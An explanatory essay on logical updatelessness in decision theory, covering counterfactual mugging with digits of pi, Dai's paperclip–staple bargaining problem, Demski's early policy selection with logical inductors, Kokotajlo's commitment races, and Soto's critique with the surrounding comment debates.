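An agent can choose a policy without reading another program's source code, but it can't avoid knowing what it has already concluded. Some facts that would change its choice are mathematical, so it can discover them just by thinking.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks which digit of pi is in position 10¹⁰⁰. Most people would give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about 1/10. These probabilities reflect *logical uncertainty* rather than randomness, because the digit is fixed and people are unsure of it only because they haven't calculated it.

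UDT1.1 has the agent choose a policy before reading its input, but it doesn't limit what M may prove while the agent compares policies. If M works out a digit of pi during that comparison, the digit affects the value of every policy. The agent can set Omega's message aside and come back to it later, but it can't set aside what M has proved, because that result is already part of the calculation that picks the policy.

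This is not a problem for Dai's numbered copies, because they discover the same facts and still choose the same policy. It is a problem when an agent would benefit from coordinating with a version of itself in a situation that the calculation shows to be impossible.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, replaces Omega's coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 had it been odd. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to "even". Paying is worth

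$10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p),

which is positive if p is above 1/101, or about 1%. Before the agent calculates the digit, p is 1/2 and paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Once it knows the digit is odd, paying is worth −$100.

UDT1.1 pays when Omega uses a coin, because the result reaches the agent only as input. When Omega uses a digit, the agent pays if its M can't calculate the digit but refuses if M can, even though it has kept its prior and left its input unread. To pay with both the coin and the digit, the agent needs *logical updatelessness*, which means not conditioning its choice on facts it has computed or observed.

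*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives a reason to want this. Suppose you are writing the program that will meet Omega. You can't calculate the digit yet, but the program will be able to. If you think odd and even are equally likely, you probably want the program to pay even when it has a proof that it will lose the $100.

A reader of the same post took it to imply that UDT needs a *logical prior*, a set of weights on mathematical statements that its programmer builds in from the start. These weights would express how much the programmer cares about each possibility. A prior over coin tosses covers worlds that could have existed, but it is hard to say how much anyone should care about a world where pi has a different millionth digit.

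### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai 2012) describes a problem for two agents, one that wants to maximize paperclips and one that wants to maximize staples. Omega creates a universe and gives one of them control of it. The millionth digit of pi determines which agent gets control and what the universe can produce.

| Millionth digit | Agent in control | If it keeps control | If it hands control to the other |
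|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | Staple maximiser | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

Omega tells the paperclip maximiser that the digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser checks the calculation. The staple maximiser then asks for the universe. It argues that the paperclip maximiser, before it knew the digit, would have wanted a deal in which whichever of them got control gave it to the other.

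The staple maximiser is right about that. At even odds, the deal is worth an expected 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips, compared with 5 × 10⁹ without it. Even if the paperclip maximiser had been 99.9999% sure that the digit was odd, the deal would have been worth 10¹⁴ paperclips to it, and keeping control only about 10¹⁰. The deal stops being attractive only when the probability of "even" falls below about one in ten billion. But once the paperclip maximiser is certain, handing over control gets it no paperclips at all. (Doubts about the arithmetic don't help. If Omega and the paperclip maximiser both miscalculated, the universe is still the one Omega made after getting "odd".)

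Dai sees a problem with either answer. If the paperclip maximiser should hand over the universe, agents should honour deals they would have made without knowing things they do know. He asks how far this goes, and what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the maximiser should refuse, he asks whether making the deal before learning the digit would also be wrong.

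He also gives a more practical version, in which two people building an AI together have to decide how much weight it gives each person's goals. They could fix the weights now, but the weights will probably look wrong once they learn how efficiently the AI can achieve each set of goals. They could have the AI set the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule. Or they could bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

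### Should the paperclip maximiser honour the deal?

One reader argued that agents should coordinate using whatever knowledge they share. In counterfactual mugging, the versions of the agent that see heads and tails know different things, so they have to set the coin's result aside to agree on a policy. The paperclip and staple maximisers both know the digit, so they can use it, and the reader concluded that the paperclip maximiser should keep the universe. The reader added that an agent can learn which of several possible worlds it is in by making an observation, whereas by learning a mathematical fact it can find out that one of those worlds was never possible.

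Dai replied with a variation. Suppose Omega explains the game before the paperclip maximiser can calculate the digit, and offers to replace its decision theory with one that will hand over control. By the calculation above, the maximiser should accept. So an agent that would keep the universe has a decision theory it would want to replace. UDT1 would make this change to itself, and UDT2 would hand over the universe without needing to change itself. The reader switched sides more than once and ended up unsure what the right decision was. Dai said he was in a similar state.

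Another commenter on Dai's post defended handing over control with an argument about the digit-of-pi mugging. The commenter's premise was that a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing. Suppose an agent has to write a program to face Omega before it can calculate the digit. It only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. This is the same as accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An agent willing to bet on digits of pi at all should take that bet, so it should also pay Omega later, when it knows the digit.

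The first reader objected that the program could calculate the digit and act on the result. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so a program that pays only when the digit is even never pays. The argument is a good one for agents that choose before they know the digit, but it does little to persuade an agent that already knows it, because that agent can reject the opening premise.

The commenter also argued for paying because about half of all such digits favour the agent. Over many games with different digits, an agent that always pays averages $4,950 a game. The first reader answered that this is a different problem, and the two agreed that anyone who has the larger set of games in mind should say so. The long-run average is probably the best reason to pay. An agent that expects many games doesn't have to care about impossible worlds, because about half of the digits really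 will be even.

### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a way to get most of the benefits of logical updatelessness without a special prior. The agent chooses its policy after a little thinking and uses the rest of its thinking to carry the policy out. It forms its beliefs with a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve the longer it runs. If the agent has time for n steps, it proceeds as follows:

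1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be the logarithm of n.
2. It uses these early beliefs to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a limited list. Here, a policy is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks one at random, so that it can learn what happens under policies it wouldn't normally choose.
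4. It runs the inductor for all n steps, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

The agent's later beliefs now have the same role as the unread input in UDT1.1. Suppose that n is a million and that calculating the digit takes 5,000 steps. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, the agent picks its policy after about 20 steps. It doesn't know the digit yet, so it values paying at $4,950 and adopts a policy of paying. It may calculate the digit later, but that won't change what it does. If f(n) were 10,000, the agent could already know the digit when it chose, and would then refuse.

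The method also helps an agent that has more computing time than the predictor it faces. Suppose the predictor fills Box B only if it expects the agent to take only Box B. The agent can work out what the predictor concluded, and then it has no reason to leave the $1,000 in Box A. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves Box B empty. Dai designed UDT2 for a similar problem between a fast agent and a slow one.

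Demski's agent avoids this if it chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The predictor then fills Box B if the agent's policy is to leave Box A behind. If the predictor fills Box B whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to leave Box A behind, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time. With $1,000 in Box A and $1,000,000 in Box B, this earns it almost $50 more on average.

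Early beliefs help because they are uncertain. Until further thinking removes the correlation, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the predictor's choice, as imperfect copies can with each other's choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How early is too early?

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it works only if someone picks a suitable f. An agent that chooses too late already knows the facts it needed to ignore, while one that chooses too early still has chaotic beliefs and may commit itself to a foolish policy. A smaller f(n) lets the agent pay in muggings that use easier calculations, but it also makes the agent take sillier possibilities seriously. Demski offers no rule for deciding when the agent should choose.

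Armstrong asked whether the agent could check for muggings at the beginning and decide immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the agent's beliefs would then be too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested that the agent could use its beliefs after f(f(n)) steps to decide how to use its beliefs after f(n) steps. Martín Soto replied that this adds protection against learning too much, but the agent would make the most important decision when it knows even less. Demski thinks an agent could give up control to beings we don't think exist if it chooses too early, and could miss chances to cooperate if it chooses too late. Demski would prefer to be guided by human intuitions about which facts to set aside.

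An agent can know some facts from the start. Suppose someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that it will. The agent dislikes planting but prefers it to never existing. It will plant the flowers if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. But if its programmers included facts about the agent among its starting axioms, it knows from the start that it exists, so it has no earlier point at which to choose.

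In another problem, choosing early doesn't seem to help. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up only if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5 and getting blown up is worth 0. Suppose the agent had an early proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove early that crossing leads to 0, crossing does lead to 0. The agent can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put. As long as f(n) keeps growing with n, the early stage will eventually find this proof. Demski presents the argument as an unchecked sketch, and Paul Christiano doubted that it works.

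### Commitment races

How long to think becomes a strategic question when other agents are deciding the same thing. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. It therefore gains by committing before the others do, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins.

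Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent can lose its advantage by seeing the other's move or by working out through reasoning that the other has committed.

The Chicken payoffs in the previous section show how this can go wrong: −9 each if both dare, 3 each if both swerve, and 5 against 1 if only one dares. Suppose an agent thinks the other will swerve with probability q. Its choices are worth

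dare: 5q − 9(1 − q)

swerve: 3q + (1 − q).

Daring is better if q is above 5/6. At q = 0.9, for example, daring has an expected payoff of 3.6 and swerving 2.8. If the agent thinks for longer before it commits, it might discover that the other has already committed to daring, and its best reply would then be to swerve for a payoff of 1. If both agents start at q = 0.9 and commit immediately, they both dare and get −9 each.

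Agents can also clash while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 10 units of a resource and AI 2 has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 units each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives AI 1 about 6.7 and AI 2 about 3.3. If each AI favours the rule that gives it more, AI 1 demands 6.7 units and AI 2 demands 5, which adds up to 11.7, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share. They might meet only years after making their commitments, and then have to fight.

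Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early leads agents to do so before they have thought of a more sensible commitment, even though the problem seems easy to foresee. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but an AI could rewrite its own code to bind itself more firmly than a person can. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. The argument shows that agents can have a motive to commit too soon, but in Chicken they act on it only if they are confident that others will back down. Nobody knows how common such confidence would be.

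### Does being updateless help?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that advanced AI systems are unlikely to avoid these problems by being updateless, as some people expected they would. Learning a fact can help an agent make better decisions, but once its actions depend on the fact, others may be able to exploit that dependence. The drivers who commit at q = 0.9 behave updatelessly, since each chooses the best policy according to its early beliefs and sticks to it.

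Soto argues against having the agent learn everything and then decide which facts to use, because if this decision depends on the facts, the agent has already lost its strategic advantage, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless. There is an exception when the agent can foresee exactly where a fact will be useful, though agents rarely can. For example, if the agent will need a digit of pi only for a question on a quiz show, it can commit to calculating the digit there, giving the answer and then forgetting it.

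Soto and Demski tried to reconcile learning with strategy in a model based on logical inductors, but the model did not determine what the agent should update on, so they still had to specify it. Soto's personal judgement, which is not the output of a model, is that there is less than a 50% chance that most superintelligent systems will adopt the same high level of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

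Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn. An updateless agent learns a fact and responds as its earlier self would have wanted, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant unless someone punishes it just for knowing it. This is right, and easy to prove for a single agent. The agent can choose a policy that ignores the information, so by its prior, the best policy with the information is worth at least as much as the best policy without it.

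Soto accepted this and said that the real problem is deciding in advance which facts should affect the agent's actions. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may clash. The two drivers can crash even if each is willing to learn anything, because each can still choose "dare whatever I learn" as the best policy by its prior. Yudkowsky's point also covers only information that arrives after the agent has chosen its policy, so it doesn't determine how much the agent should calculate beforehand.

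Another commenter proposed discouraging bullies. The agent first tries to agree on a fair arrangement, such as taking turns to dare, which gives each driver 3 on average. If it finds that the other driver has committed to daring, it dares too with probability r. The bully then gets 5 − 14r on average, which is less than 3 when r is above 1/7. At r = 1/7, the agent itself averages about −0.43, when swerving would have given it 1. This policy deters a bully that predicts it and wants the best payoff. Soto replied that the other driver might instead commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own.

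A commenter also suggested that the agent keep its prior when it observes something but use everything it can calculate. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it could still cooperate with copies and predictors in many cases. It would lose in muggings decided by a digit of pi, but the commenter considered this acceptable because such muggings are probably rare. UDT1.1 behaves this way if M calculates as much as it can.

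Soto had two doubts. First, philosophers such as Quine have questioned whether facts of logic can be sharply distinguished from facts of experience. Second, an agent that updates on its calculations may still meet others that don't, and that hope to exploit it. The second doubt is more serious. The rule removes the agent's own motive to stop thinking early, but it doesn't protect the agent from others that stop early. If the agent calculates that the other driver has committed to daring, its best reply is still to swerve.

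### Later work on early commitments

More recent writing focuses more on which commitments are safe to make. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) notes that AI systems could commit themselves by creating agents that must follow instructions anyone can check. Such commitments could support cooperation or lock in incompatible demands. The Center researches safe Pareto improvements, which both DiGiovanni and colleagues and Sauerberg and Oesterheld use to make such clashes less harmful.

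Dai's practical question comes up again in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, which describes a future where the United States and China agree to share resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. This resembles the paperclip and staple deal if it were made at the right time, while both sides were still ignorant. The two countries don't need logical updatelessness to make the agreement, but they need a way to enforce it once they know which of them has gained the advantage.

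A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) separates using coordination that already exists from creating it. Instances of one agent already share a policy, so choosing that policy updatelessly is the best way to use the link between them. Agents that have never considered each other have no such link yet. To begin coordinating, each has to let some new computation, such as a contract that others also follow, influence what it does. This is a logical update, and it may break some properties that updateless agents are supposed to have. The commenter thinks an agent should choose a contract that fits its values without first working out what will result from signing, since it usually can't know that until everyone has signed. The two AIs with different ideas of fairness could avoid their fight by signing the same contract, but they would have to find one that both accept before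 either commits to punishing the other.
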